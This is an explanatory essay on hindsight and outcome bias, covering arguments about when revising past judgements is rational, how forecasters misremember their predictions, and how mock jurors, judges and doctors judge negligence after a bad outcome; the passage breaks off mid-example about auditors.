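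Revision is also rational only if people's judgement is reliable. Suppose that claims someone rates ten points higher turn out to be true only five points more often. The justified revision is then half as large, and the uncertainty needed to justify the revision in Fischhoff's average case rises from 16 points to 23. If the person's ratings are unrelated to the truth, no amount of uncertainty justifies a revision.

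Fischhoff's results allow a rough check on this. Each passage had four possible endings, one of them true. Readers who had heard no ending gave the true ones an average probability of 25.5%, barely above the 25% that an equal split would give. Readers who had heard the true endings and tried to ignore them thought they would have said 35.8%. Four events are too few to show how good uninformed readers generally are at foresight. For these events, though, the informed readers treated the true ending as a strong clue to what an uninformed reader would have said, when it was almost no clue at all.

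### The number on the record

Readers of Dorst's post objected that he had changed the question. If someone asks a friend in 2022 to predict the next US president, and later asks what the prediction was, the only correct answer is the one the friend gave in 2022. One reader doubted that people have a hidden "real" opinion behind the number they honestly state. Another pointed out that learning the answers to an exam afterwards does not entitle anyone to say they knew them during it.

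Dorst replied that anyone who rejects his conclusion must either reject Bayesian updating or deny that people's opinions are correlated with the truth. He thinks critics unknowingly deny the correlation by assuming that people know exactly what their opinions were, an assumption he calls a radical idealisation. In his account, the number a person states is her best estimate of her opinion. If that first estimate was wrong, a later one that takes the outcome into account may be more accurate.

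This answers a question about what someone thought, but not one about what she said. Someone who remembers saying 60% should report 60%, even if she now believes she was more or less confident than that at the time.

People who have forgotten their forecast can be unsure what it was, even though the number is fixed. Dorst's theorem applies to a forgotten answer as well as to a hidden opinion, and the model of rational memory by Wilson and colleagues uses the same idea. But this does not imply that rational people will remember their forecasts as better than they were.

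Suppose a calibrated forecaster gave 100 events a 60% chance and another 100 events an 80% chance, and 60 of the first group and 80 of the second happened. She has forgotten which number she gave to which event. For an event whose outcome she does not know, her best guess is that she said 70%. For one she knows happened, her best guess is 71.4%, the average of the numbers she gave to the 140 events that happened. Her guesses are too high for some events and too low for others, but the errors cancel out.

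When researchers compare her recollections with her original answers, they should find an average hindsight shift of zero, even though she has used the outcomes. If they instead compare her recollections with the guesses of people who don't know the outcomes and answer 70%, they will find a difference of 1.4 points and may call it bias. Researchers make this kind of comparison when they use control questions in the memory design, so they can count a small amount of accurate inference as hindsight bias.

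In their study of Nixon's trips, Fischhoff and Beyth compared the probabilities students remembered giving with those they had actually given. For events they thought had happened, about three quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. If they had used the outcomes accurately, roughly as many should have erred in the other direction. The students may have trusted their own foresight too much, which is the error Dorst allows for, or they may have confused what they knew with what they had said, and neither would justify the revision.

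### Which experiments the arguments cover

Whether any of these arguments can excuse a hindsight shift depends on what the researchers asked.

| What participants judge | Argument that could justify a shift | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| How probable an ending was, given a passage | Hedden and Bronfman on uncertain support | Readers are unsure what the passage supports |
| What they would have said without the outcome | Dorst | They are unsure what they would have thought, and that opinion would have tracked the truth |
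| What uninformed people said about the same passage | Hedden, extended from evidence to belief | Those people's answers tended to follow the evidence |
| What an insider should have expected | Hedden on unseen evidence, Sanchirico | The insider knew things the participant does not |
| What number they gave earlier | Dorst's theorem, applied to memory | They have forgotten it, and their errors balance out |

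Hedden extends his argument from evidence to belief in a footnote, reasoning that people's confidence is usually at least roughly proportional to their evidence. His point about unseen evidence applies only weakly to Fischhoff's first experiment, because readers judged the endings only from the passage in front of them.

Fischhoff's random assignment of endings shows that hearing an ending causes the shift, but not that the shift is unreasonable, because the readers did not know that most of the endings were false. A reader who believed the ending she heard could reasonably treat it as a clue to what the passage supported. If that ending was false, she was misled by the experimenter rather than by her own reasoning.

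Mikkel Gerken objects to Hedden's picture of psychology in *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias* (2024). He restates Hedden's main insights as two principles and argues that researchers often already recognise them, use them in their explanations and design studies around them. He thinks there is ample evidence for both hindsight bias and outcome bias, and that psychologists are not generally mistaking good reasoning for error.

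Early work suggests that psychologists knew about the problem. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, wrote that outcomes have no direct role in evaluating a decision but "may play an appropriate indirect role". Someone who does not know what probabilities a decision-maker had in mind may assume that an outcome was more probable if it happened than if it didn't. Sanchirico credits the experimental literature with recognising this, and found almost no mention of it in legal writing on hindsight bias.

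Researchers who recognise the problem may still fail to avoid it in their experiments. Baron and Hershey gave participants the statistics that a fictional doctor had used, so that they could learn nothing more from the outcome about what the doctor knew. Sanchirico objects that participants could still have assumed that the doctor had learned something from training or from examining the patient. He is also unsure that another of their experiments, which used decks of cards, ruled out this kind of inference. Participants who did not understand the probabilities might have supposed that the player did, in which case the result would have been evidence of how well the player had reasoned.

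Fischhoff's definition in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* gives psychologists another defence, because it counts an outcome's influence as bias only if people fail to notice it. A juror who thinks "the derailment makes me suspect that the staff had seen warning signs" knows how the outcome has influenced her, so she is not biased in this sense. But most experiments measure how far judgements shift and not whether people notice the influence, so psychologists rarely collect the evidence this defence needs. When readers are told to ignore the ending and fail to, that is some indirect evidence that they had not noticed its influence.

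A cleaner test would remove the possibility of a justified shift. Sanchirico describes an experiment by Kelman, Fallas and Folger in which participants judged gamblers who had bet on a loaded die. The participants learned, in effect, that the gamblers could not have known the die was loaded. If people who understand this still think the gamblers should have expected the result, neither unseen evidence nor better reasoning can explain why. Sanchirico also proposes that experimenters vary how much the people being judged could have known. A rational shift should grow with their access to information and disappear when they have none, so any shift that remains without access is bias.

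## Forecasting and learning from one's own record

An outcome can be a fair clue to how strong the earlier evidence was. But a forecaster who wants to improve has to compare what happened with what she predicted, and hindsight bias makes her remember her prediction as more accurate than it was.

### Why a flattering memory protects bad rules

In his 1975 paper, Fischhoff argued that people who try to understand the past are also testing the rules they use to predict the future. When a result surprises someone, the rule that led her to expect something else has failed a test, which gives her a reason to change it. If she remembers half expecting the result, the rule seems to have passed. Fischhoff called such tests "inordinately weak" and presumed, though his experiments did not test this, that people who rely on them find little reason to change their rules.

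He also described what people caught unprepared may instead conclude about where they went wrong. If the event now seems to have been likely all along, they can only blame themselves for not acting on what they apparently knew. They may resolve to act sooner next time, even though the fault was in their forecast.

In *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock (2007) described political advisers who learned almost nothing from Mikhail Gorbachev's rise and the Soviet collapse. Those on the left had been sure that Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot, and those on the right that the Soviet Union was permanent. Both groups explained away their wrong predictions. They had political reasons for doing this, so hindsight bias was probably only part of why they learned so little.

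In *Hindsight bias* (2007), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky restated Fischhoff's argument in terms of probability. A model should be judged by how much probability it assigned to what happened, and people with hindsight bias think their model assigned much more than it did.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten independent events a 60% chance, and six of them happen. Under her forecasts, the probability of that exact set of results was 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁴, or about 0.0012. If she had given each event a 50% chance, it would have been 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.0010. The results therefore favour her forecasts over 50% forecasts by only about 1.2 to 1.

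Later she remembers saying 70% for the six events that happened and 50% for the four that did not. Her method now seems to have given the results a probability of 0.7⁶ × 0.5⁴, or about 0.0074, which is 7.5 times the probability the coin gave them. If she started with even odds that her method was better than a coin, she should be 55% confident that it is, but her remembered forecasts will make her 88% confident.

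### Scoring the real and the remembered forecasts

Forecasting tournaments usually use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The table shows Brier scores for the same forecaster and adds a second round of ten similar events, six of which again happen.

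| Forecasts | Squared error, six events that happened | Squared error, four that did not | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As she made them: 60% for all | 0.16 each | 0.36 each | 0.24 |
| As she remembers them: 70% and 50% | 0.09 each | 0.25 each | 0.15 |
| Second round, with more confidence: 80% for all | 0.04 each | 0.64 each | 0.28 |

Her real score is barely better than she would get by always saying 50%, but her remembered score looks respectable. If a colleague's method scored 0.20 on the same events, she would wrongly prefer her own.

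The remembered forecasts also suggest the wrong correction. Every event she remembers rating at 70% happened, and none of those she remembers rating at 50% did, so she appears to predict well but with too little confidence. But if she raises her forecasts to 80% in the second round, she does worse than if she had said 50% every time.

The students who forecast the outcomes of Nixon's trips could have made the same mistake, because the forecasts they remembered did not show how often an event took place after they had judged it unlikely.

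Bernstein and colleagues report that overconfidence increases hindsight bias. Hindsight bias also keeps people from noticing their own overconfidence, so it could help to sustain that overconfidence.

### Experts who misremembered their forecasts

In 1988 Tetlock asked experts how likely the Communist Party was to lose its monopoly on power in the Soviet Union within five years. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, and in 1992 and 1993 he asked the experts to recall their answers. On average, they recalled a figure 31 percentage points higher than they had given, and one who had said 20% recalled 70%. The Independent's *I thought Sunak would be PM. Here's what I got wrong* (2022) quotes this result from *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's book with Dan Gardner.

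An expert who misremembers her 10% forecast as 41% loses most of what she could learn from the outcome. If a colleague said 50%, the collapse was five times as probable on the colleague's view as on hers, which gives her a good reason to take the colleague more seriously. With the misremembered forecast, the ratio falls to 1.2.

Some of the 31 points may be due to ordinary forgetting. An expert who has forgotten saying 10% has far more room to guess too high than too low, and a single question about something that happened can't show whether people make the same error about things that didn't. But forgetting that only pulls answers towards the middle of the scale can't explain why someone who said 20% would remember saying 70%, because 70% is past the middle.

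Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers many more questions over almost 20 years. Experts rated three possible outcomes for each question. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that many of them later claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they had. Menand adds in *Everybody's an Expert*, his New Yorker review of Tetlock's book, that some became defensive when Tetlock's researchers pointed this out.

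Tetlock sorted his experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ones. The foxes forecast better and showed less hindsight bias. By Tetlock's calculation, foxes who met an unexpected result changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount Bayes' rule prescribed, and hedgehogs by 19%. In some exercises, the hedgehogs changed their beliefs in the wrong direction.

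The people who misremembered most revised their beliefs least, as Fischhoff's argument implies. But attachment to one big idea could explain both. Someone attached to an idea has a motive to misremember failed forecasts based on it and a separate motive to keep the idea, so the false memories may not be why the hedgehogs failed to learn.

### Does the bias make later judgements worse?

In an experiment reported in *Never underestimate your opponent*, Danz (2020) avoided that problem by controlling who was exposed to hindsight. Participants saw how some of their competitors had done on past tasks, but only some participants also had after-the-fact information about those tasks. All participants then chose between a competitive tournament and a piece rate, which pays a fixed amount for each task completed.

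Suppose a competitor solved six puzzles out of ten. Someone who has seen the solutions may find the puzzles obvious and think six a poor result, while someone who has to solve them without that help is more likely to be impressed. Participants with hindsight rated themselves too highly against their competitors, and they valued taking part in the tournament 19% more. The extra entrants were mostly low performers who should have stayed out.

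This is good evidence that hindsight can cause costly decisions. But Danz's participants misjudged how hard other people's tasks had been, and did not recall forecasts of their own. The 2014 version of his study, *The curse of knowledge increases self-selection into competition*, uses the broader term "curse of knowledge" in its title and suggests that the effect may help explain why new entrepreneurs are overconfident and so many new businesses fail.

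Roese and Vohs cite research in which people whose start-ups had failed recalled being less hopeful at the outset than they had been. A founder who remembers doubting her last venture has less reason to distrust her confidence in the next one. The closest evidence that hindsight bias affects performance is still the correlation Biais and Weber found among investment bankers, which doesn't establish causation.

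Stephen Hoch and George Loewenstein, in *Outcome Feedback* (1989), argued that feedback does more good than Fischhoff's argument suggests. They said that learning an answer has two effects. People overestimate how easy the question is for those who don't know the answer, which is hindsight bias. But when the answer surprises them, they also learn that the question is hard, so they can become better at telling hard questions from easy ones.

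Some invented figures show how both can happen at once. A teacher guesses what share of her class will answer three questions correctly.

| Question | True share | Her guess without the answers | Her guess with the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 55% | 90% |
| Medium | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Hard | 20% | 45% | 50% |

Her guesses were right on average without the answers, and with them they are 20 points too high on average. But they now track the differences between questions much better. If she knew about her bias and subtracted 20 points from each guess, she would be within 10 points on every question, compared with errors of up to 25 before. Most people don't know how much to subtract, so the distortion matters even when the information is useful.

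Gross, Kreis and colleagues found that people learn something general from the answers, which supports the same view. People instead lose knowledge of how wrong their guesses tend to be. Fischhoff's argument is therefore more convincing about people's confidence in their own judgement than about their knowledge of the world. It is also weaker for anyone who revises a rule as soon as they are surprised, before their memory of the forecast has had time to change.

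Even people with accurate memories may learn little if the feedback is poor. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2013) studied how people judge from a series of signals whether the system producing them has changed, as a manager might judge from a few weak months of sales whether demand has fallen. People in such tasks react too much to the signals and pay too little attention to how noisy or stable the system is. Each participant made judgements in just one of 12 environments, over 20 trials of 10 periods each.

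In Li, Massey and Wu's study, average performance improved with practice, though the error did not go away. People improved significantly in some environments and hardly at all in others, depending heavily on how consistent the feedback was. This result matters to Fischhoff's claim, although the study was not about hindsight bias. A failure to learn from experience does not by itself show that people have misremembered their forecasts. Political forecasters get late and erratic feedback, which would be hard to learn from even with perfect recall.

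### What written forecasts fix

Yudkowsky's remedy is to write predictions down in advance. This does not stop people's memory of their predictions from changing. People who wrote down forecasts about Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union still misremembered them later, so a written record helps only if people go back and read it.

A dated forecast also helps when the forecaster and her audience disagree about its value. The CIA (1999), in a publication on how people evaluate intelligence, warned that analysts overestimate the quality of their past work while others underestimate its value. An analyst can sincerely think "I told them so" about a report that its reader thinks only stated the obvious. Rereading the original report can correct the analyst's view, but correcting the reader's view also requires a record of what the reader expected before reading it.

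Written forecasts can remain useful for decades. *Long range subjective probability* scores predictions about changes in national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. The predictions could not be fully checked until 2022. Specialists were more accurate than generalists about nuclear weapons but not about borders. Researchers could not have learned this by asking the experts in 2022 what they used to think.

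When nobody wrote down a forecast, market prices can sometimes be used instead. A reader of Yudkowsky's post had learned at school that everyone in Europe knew the First World War was coming, but later read a summary of research by the historian Niall Ferguson, who found that the bond markets had not treated war as likely. Although bond prices reflect only investors' expectations, they were recorded before the war, so hindsight could not have altered them.

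*Predicting The Past* (2026) proposes applying the methods of forecasting tournaments to history. Experts would practise "retrodiction", predicting what new evidence about the past would show if it became available. A historian might predict what an unopened archive contains. Almost any account of a war can be made to fit a known outcome, so predicting the contents of unseen documents would be a much stricter test of the historian's ideas.

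### What they leave open

A written forecast still leaves room for hindsight bias if it gives the probability in words rather than numbers. In March 1951, American intelligence analysts under Sherman Kent reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet Union would attack Yugoslavia. Kent later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. No attack came, so the forecast's Brier score would be 0.04 if the phrase meant 20% and 0.64 if it meant 80%. An analyst who rereads the phrase after the outcome is known can sincerely misremember having meant the lower figure.

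People can also mark their own work generously. In *The rights and wrongs of my election predictions*, Ball reviewed his forecasts for the 2024 British election. He had predicted that the Reform party would win fewer than five seats. It won five, and he graded himself "Pretty damn close". The miss was small, but the prediction was wrong. He had also predicted that turnout would not be "that low", which could be marked only because he added a range of 60–65%. Turnout was 60%. His forecast that two politicians' seats would be "closer than expected" had no range, and its accuracy depends on whose expectations one uses.

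Tetlock's experts made excuses for their failed predictions even with numbers in front of them. According to Collins, they commonly called their own failures near misses but almost never did the same for other people's. Some said they had made "the right mistake", because it was better to be safe than sorry. Tetlock adjusted the scoring to allow for such defences, and the hedgehogs still did worse than the foxes.

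Choosing which forecasts to count can mislead as much as misremembering them. Suppose someone makes 100 forecasts of 60%, of which 60 come true, and later recalls all the successes but only half of the 40 failures. She will think that 60 out of 80 came true, or 75%, even if she correctly remembers giving each one 60%. To prevent this, she has to decide in advance which forecasts will count and then score all of them. She still learns nothing about surprises she never thought to forecast. Another reader of Yudkowsky's post raised a related worry, that people can't easily tell beforehand where hindsight bias will be worst.

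Recording a forecast can lead people to make the opposite error of learning too much from one result. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock points out that the best experts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning the 2016 US presidential election. Donald Trump's victory does not make 70% a bad forecast. It is only weak evidence in favor of a 50% forecast over a 70% one, because the 50% forecast made his victory about 1.7 times as probable (50% against 30%). It is much stronger evidence in favor of the 70% forecast over a 99% one, because the 70% forecast made his victory 30 times as probable.

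Moderate forecasts take a long time to test. Someone guessing by coin toss would get at least six out of ten right about 38% of the time, and at least 60 out of 100 about 3% of the time. A forecaster with fewer results can over-correct, as a columnist in The Independent concluded he had when he reviewed his predictions for 2022. He had been wrong about the Conservative Party all year, so he assumed that it would stumble on to disaster. Its MPs then limited the damage, much as he had expected at the start of the year.

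Tournaments offer a better chance to learn, because forecasters answer many questions with clear deadlines. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* summarises the results of Tetlock's team in a tournament sponsored by US intelligence agencies. The most accurate forecasters were more intelligent and knew more about politics. They also thought more open-mindedly and spent more time deliberating and updating their forecasts. Training in probability and working in teams also helped.

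The project recorded and scored everybody's forecasts, so keeping score cannot explain why some people did better than others. The project also does not show how much the scores improved anyone's judgement. To measure that, tournament organizers would have to show some forecasters their past predictions and results, show others only the results, and compare how well the two groups predict the next set of events.

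## Judging past decisions: negligence, medicine and inquiries

Courts and inquiries usually become involved because something went wrong, and they must work out what somebody should have expected. They seldom have a record of what people expected beforehand, whereas forecasters can write down their expectations and check them later.

To win a negligence case in the United States, a claimant has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them harm. Jurors must judge the breach by what the defendant knew, or should have known, before the harm occurred. In 1947 the judge Learned Hand expressed the test as a formula. A defendant who skips a precaution is negligent if

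B < P × L

B is the cost (or "burden") of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the loss the accident would cause. Accountants can often supply B and L, but jurors have to estimate P knowing that the accident happened. If that knowledge raises their estimate, they may think it was careless to skip a precaution that was not worth its cost beforehand.

### Mock juries

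Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested this with 76 Stanford students and a half-hour recorded hearing about a new drawbridge in Duluth. Some students acted as a planning committee and decided whether the city should pay an operator to watch the bridge through the winter. The others acted as jurors and heard that the city had not hired an operator, that a barge and ice had jammed under the bridge in its first winter, and that a flooded bakery was suing.

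The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so both groups had instructions to favour the operator only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. The witnesses gave nearly the same evidence in both versions. Only 24% of the committee members voted to hire the operator, but 57% of the jurors held the city liable for not hiring one.

The probability estimates differed much less than the verdicts. Based on the averages Kamin and Rachlinski report for each side of the vote, the overall estimate was about 9% for the committee and about 13% for the jurors. This four-point difference mattered because the two estimates fell on opposite sides of the 10% line. But Kamin and Rachlinski concede that people may have chosen a side first and then a number to match. The estimates clustered at 5% and 15%, and people who had voted the same way gave similar estimates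 whether or not they knew about the flood.

In *Determinations of Negligence and the Hindsight Bias*, LaBine and LaBine (1996) asked 297 local residents to judge a therapist who was treating a potentially dangerous patient. A legal rule known as Tarasoff requires therapists who decide that a patient may be dangerous to take steps to protect possible victims. Some residents read that the patient became violent, some read that he did not, and some read no ending. Those who read about violence rated it as more foreseeable and the therapist's actions as less reasonable. *Hindsight Evidence* (Wittlin, 2016) reports that 24% of the residents who read about violence found the therapist negligent, compared with 9% of those who read no ending and 6% of those who read that nothing happened.

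In *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases*, Hastie, Schkade and Payne (1999) showed people eligible for jury service a video about a railway whose track the authorities had declared hazardous. One group said whether the railway should obey an order to stop running trains there. The rest learned that a train had derailed and said whether the railway should pay punitive damages, which courts impose to punish reckless conduct. The table includes these results and those of trial judges who considered the same case. Both sets of results are taken from *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damages Awards* (Hastie and Viscusi, 2002).

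| Who judged | Decision | Against it, no outcome known | Against it, bad outcome known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Not hiring a bridge operator | 24% | 57% |
| Local residents | The therapist's treatment | 9% | 24% |
| Potential jurors | Running trains on the track | 33% | 67% |
| Trial judges | Running trains on the track | 15% | 25% |

The two groups in the railway study answered different questions. But recklessness is harder to prove than a mistake about safety, so this difference should, if anything, have lowered the second figure.

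None of these people deliberated as a jury, which the law professor Richard Lempert considered a reason for caution. Hastie and Viscusi agree, but they cite research suggesting that group discussion seldom cures a strong individual bias. Discussion may even increase the bias's effect on verdicts, because, as Wittlin notes, the side with a majority on a jury's first ballot usually wins. If a third of people oppose the railway, opponents would have a first-ballot majority on about 7% of randomly drawn 12-person juries. If two thirds oppose it, the figure is 82%.

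The evidence on judges is mixed. The rise from 15% to 25% was not statistically significant. In another study, about 900 judges were as likely to find that police had grounds for a search whether or not they knew what it had uncovered. But Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes a 2016 study by Oeberst and Goeckenjan in which knowing the outcome biased judges' assessments of negligence.

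In two of these studies, verdicts shifted more than one would expect from hindsight bias alone. If people's readiness to blame follows a bell curve, a rise from 24% to 57% equals a d of about 0.9, more than twice the average of 0.39 that Guilbault and colleagues found for hindsight bias. Chance and selective publication may explain some of the gap. A bad result may also turn people against a decision without changing how likely they think the result was.

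### Blame that bypasses probability

That second route is outcome bias. Baron and Hershey tried to isolate it by telling people the odds. In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70. The operation kills 8% of patients. Even if only survivors gain the extra years, it raises his expected remaining life from 10 years to 13.8, so it is worthwhile on these figures. Twenty students rated the physician's decision to operate on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their ratings averaged 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

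Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, success raised the rating by 0.70 points on average. Success also raised the rating when the patient made the choice, by 0.48 points. Sanchirico's objection that participants may have credited the doctor with extra knowledge therefore cannot easily explain the whole effect.

The same students rated both versions of each case, and many said they had remembered their first answer and repeated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, avoided this problem by showing each of 692 online participants only one version of the bypass case. The effect was much larger, with a d of 0.77 to 1.1, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original study. Participants had to state the 8% death rate correctly before they could continue, so they had not missed the odds. They also had to state whether the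 operation had succeeded, which may have drawn attention to the result. Even those who said outcomes should not count showed the effect, with a d of 0.64.

Baron and Hershey thought that outcomes could influence blame both directly and by making the outcome seem more likely. *Looking back on the London Olympics* (Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015) looked for both effects in one set of data. About two weeks after the 2012 Games, 282 people in Britain and Germany rated how successful the Games had been, how foreseeable this was, and how good the decision to award them to London had been.

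People who thought the Games more successful also rated the decision more highly, with a correlation of 0.46 in Britain and 0.36 in Germany. People who thought a good result more foreseeable rated it more highly too. But the two influences were separate. Estimates of the indirect effect, in which success improves the decision's rating by making that success seem foreseeable, were close to zero in both countries.

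The study is weak evidence against the route through probability in general. Everybody knew how the Games had gone, so Blank and colleagues could not measure how much that knowledge had changed anyone's view of what was foreseeable. Someone who liked London from the start might praise both the Games and the choice of host. The ratings also covered whether choosing London was a good decision overall, and a person can reasonably consider the result when answering that. Blank and colleagues expect the balance between the two routes to vary from case to case. Unlike sports fans, jurors applying Hand's formula have to think about probability.

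The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. Reliable statistics should help if jurors blame a surgeon because they overestimate the risk of death, but jurors who blame her because a patient died may accept the statistics and still blame her.

### Doctors looking back

In 1981 Hal Arkes and colleagues gave doctors a patient's history and four possible diagnoses. Some doctors estimated the probability of each diagnosis. Others were first told which diagnosis was correct, then asked what they would have estimated without knowing. Hindsight bias was largest for the diagnoses that the first group thought least likely. Colleagues may therefore judge a doctor accused of missing a rare disease too harshly, because they may overestimate the chance of making a diagnosis most when it was hardest to make.

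Hindsight bias can also affect how radiologists read images. In 1993 Harvey, Fajardo and Innis published a study of earlier mammograms from women who were later found to have breast cancer. Radiologists found signs of cancer in about two fifths of cases when they didn't know about the later diagnosis, and in about three quarters when they did.

A radiologist who has seen a later film knows where to look, and the extra cases found this way may involve a real but faint shadow. But a competent radiologist might miss that shadow among dozens of ordinary films, and negligence depends on what a competent radiologist would have noticed. The figure from blind review also needs a comparison, because a reader who marks half of all healthy films as suspicious will catch many early cancers too. A fair test therefore mixes the disputed film with films from healthy women.

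Outcomes also affect how doctors rate each other's care. In a 1991 study, Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to review cases in which patients had been harmed. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate was about 30 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. The reviewers had a description of the care itself, so they had less reason to infer its quality from the severity of the injury.

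Not every study finds that a higher estimate of risk leads to blame. *Hindsight bias among psychiatrists* reports an experiment in which 235 psychiatrists read hypothetical cases of patients who had thought about suicide or homicide. Half also learned that the patient had killed himself or someone else soon after release. Knowing the outcome affected their estimates of the risk, but not their judgements of whether the care had met the required standard. Psychiatrists may judge care by whether a colleague took the expected steps, such as assessing the patient properly, and a patient can die even when a doctor has taken them.

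A lay juror may not separate the two questions so easily. *"Magical Thinking," Suicide, and Malpractice Litigation* gives an example of the reasoning that worries defendants: "Of course the suicide was predictable; he killed himself, didn't he?"

### Inquiries that start from the accident

An inquiry normally works backwards from a disaster. Investigators look for the events that led to it and find warnings that someone ignored. The warnings may be genuine, but this method tends to leave out everything else that was happening at the time.

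Suppose an alarm in a chemical plant sounds 200 times a year, and 199 of those alarms are false. An engineer silences the real one, as everybody on the shift does whenever the alarm sounds, and the plant explodes. A report could truthfully state that the alarm sounded 20 minutes before the explosion and the engineer switched it off, but his action would seem inexplicable unless the report also mentioned the 199 false alarms. Once they are included, the obvious remedy is a better alarm. If the inquiry only recommends dismissing him, his successor will hear the same false alarms and probably learn to silence them too.

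Baron and Hershey point out that governments do not usually set up commissions to examine policies that turned out well, so investigators rarely see the comparison cases. If ten managers skip the same precaution and one has an accident, the inquiry studies only that manager and may conclude that skipping the precaution was an extraordinary lapse when it was standard practice.

*Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field* (Gordon, 2014) describes an exercise meant to restore the point of view people had before an event. Israelis widely regard the surprise attack that began the Yom Kippur War in 1973 as a gross intelligence failure. In the exercise, trainee intelligence officers estimate the likelihood of an attack from reports much like those available before the war, disguised so that the trainees do not recognise them. According to Gordon, the trainees fail to predict the attack year after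 year, despite having studied the failure.

Gordon heard about the exercise from colleagues who had served in the intelligence corps, and gives no figures. If the account is accurate, it suggests that the reports did not point clearly to war. The officers of 1973 may still have been at fault, because they had years of experience and could have asked for more information. An exercise with real scores would also need a second set of reports from a period when no attack followed, because a trainee who predicts war every time would get this one right.

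Members of an inquiry should use their knowledge of the outcome when they make recommendations, but not when they judge the people involved. Hastie and Viscusi give the example of the space shuttle Challenger. People learned lessons about space travel from its loss that the officials who approved the launch could not have used.

### Keeping the outcome from the people who judge

Telling people to ignore an outcome has little effect, so the most direct remedy is to withhold it. Courts can split a trial so that jurors decide whether the defendant was at fault before they hear about the claimant's injuries. *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials* (2021) reports evidence that mock jurors use the severity of an injury when deciding fault, although in principle it should affect only the compensation.

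Split trials seem to help defendants. Wittlin describes a study by Zeisel and Callahan of a federal court district in Illinois, where defendants won about a third of ordinary trials and more than half of split ones. The split cases may have differed from the ordinary ones in other ways, but experiments also found an advantage for defendants. In a simulated trial by Horowitz and Bordens, jurors decided whether the defendant's product or conduct could cause the harm. Their verdicts on this question favoured the claimant 85% of the time when they heard all the issues together and 69% of the time when the issues were separate. Neither result shows which verdicts were correct.

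Splitting a trial usually hides how bad the injury was, but not that it happened. In the railway study, knowing that the derailment had happened strongly affected jurors' judgments. Whether it caused $240,000 or $24 million of damage made no difference, so hiding the size of the loss from those jurors would not have helped.

Christine Jolls, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler proposed a different split for cases with a few clear options. For example, jurors would hear that a doctor could operate or wait. Before learning which she chose, they would say whether either choice would have been negligent. They could guess that the patient had been harmed, but they would not know which choice had led to the harm.

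It is easier to keep the outcome from expert witnesses than from jurors. A lawyer can send a radiologist the earlier X-ray without the later one, or send an expert only the medical records up to the moment of the decision. The expert may still suspect that something went wrong, since lawyers seldom ask about patients who recovered. This is another reason to include ordinary cases among those the expert reviews.

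Some lawyers would rather explain the bias to the jury. Stetson University's *Im not a doctor but Im here to help* (2025) discusses a negligence case against a hospital in which the court, applying Idaho's rules, rejected an expert on hindsight bias, reasoning that the average juror already knows that "hindsight is 20/20". Knowing this may not protect jurors. In a third version of the drawbridge trial, the judge told jurors that hindsight is 20/20 and asked them to think of ways things could have turned out differently. They held the city liable 56% of the time, compared with 58% without the warning.

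Defence lawyers may be better than judges at countering hindsight bias. Wittlin reports an experiment by Stallard and Worthington in which 57% of mock jurors who knew the outcome found a company's board negligent, compared with 29% of those who didn't. When the defence lawyer urged jurors not to second-guess the board and directed their attention to the time before the outcome, the figure fell from 57% to 37%. However, a persuasive defence can reduce blame without making jurors' view of the past more accurate. Similarly, mock jurors in another study became more lenient towards an auditor after learning that a negligence verdict could end his career, but their reluctance to ruin him may have offset their hindsight bias rather than reduced it.

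### Judging by custom

The law can also avoid the question of what was foreseeable. If doctors are not liable when they follow the customary practice of competent doctors, jurors can compare a doctor's conduct with a standard the profession settled before the patient was harmed. American courts go further for company directors. Under the business judgment rule, they review directors' decisions only for bad faith and do not hold them liable for ordinary carelessness.

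The drawback of relying on custom is that a whole profession may neglect a cheap precaution, and the rule would then protect all of its members. In medicine, American legal thinking is moving away from such a rule. In 2024 the American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of the law, revised its standard to rely less on customary practice and more on what care is reasonable for the patient (Aaron, Robertson and colleagues, *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, 2025). This could improve care where custom lags behind the evidence. It could also require jurors to judge more often what a reasonable doctor would have foreseen, and knowing the outcome distorts that judgment.

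Hindsight bias in court also affects people who never go there. Bigus and Georgiou (2025) present a model in which auditors take too much care because they expect judges to be biased by hindsight. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose an ordinary audit costs $50,000 and leaves a 5% chance of a $1 million loss, for a total expected cost of $100,000. A more thorough audit costs $75,000 and leaves a 4% chance of the same loss, for a total of $115,000, so the ordinary audit is better for society.

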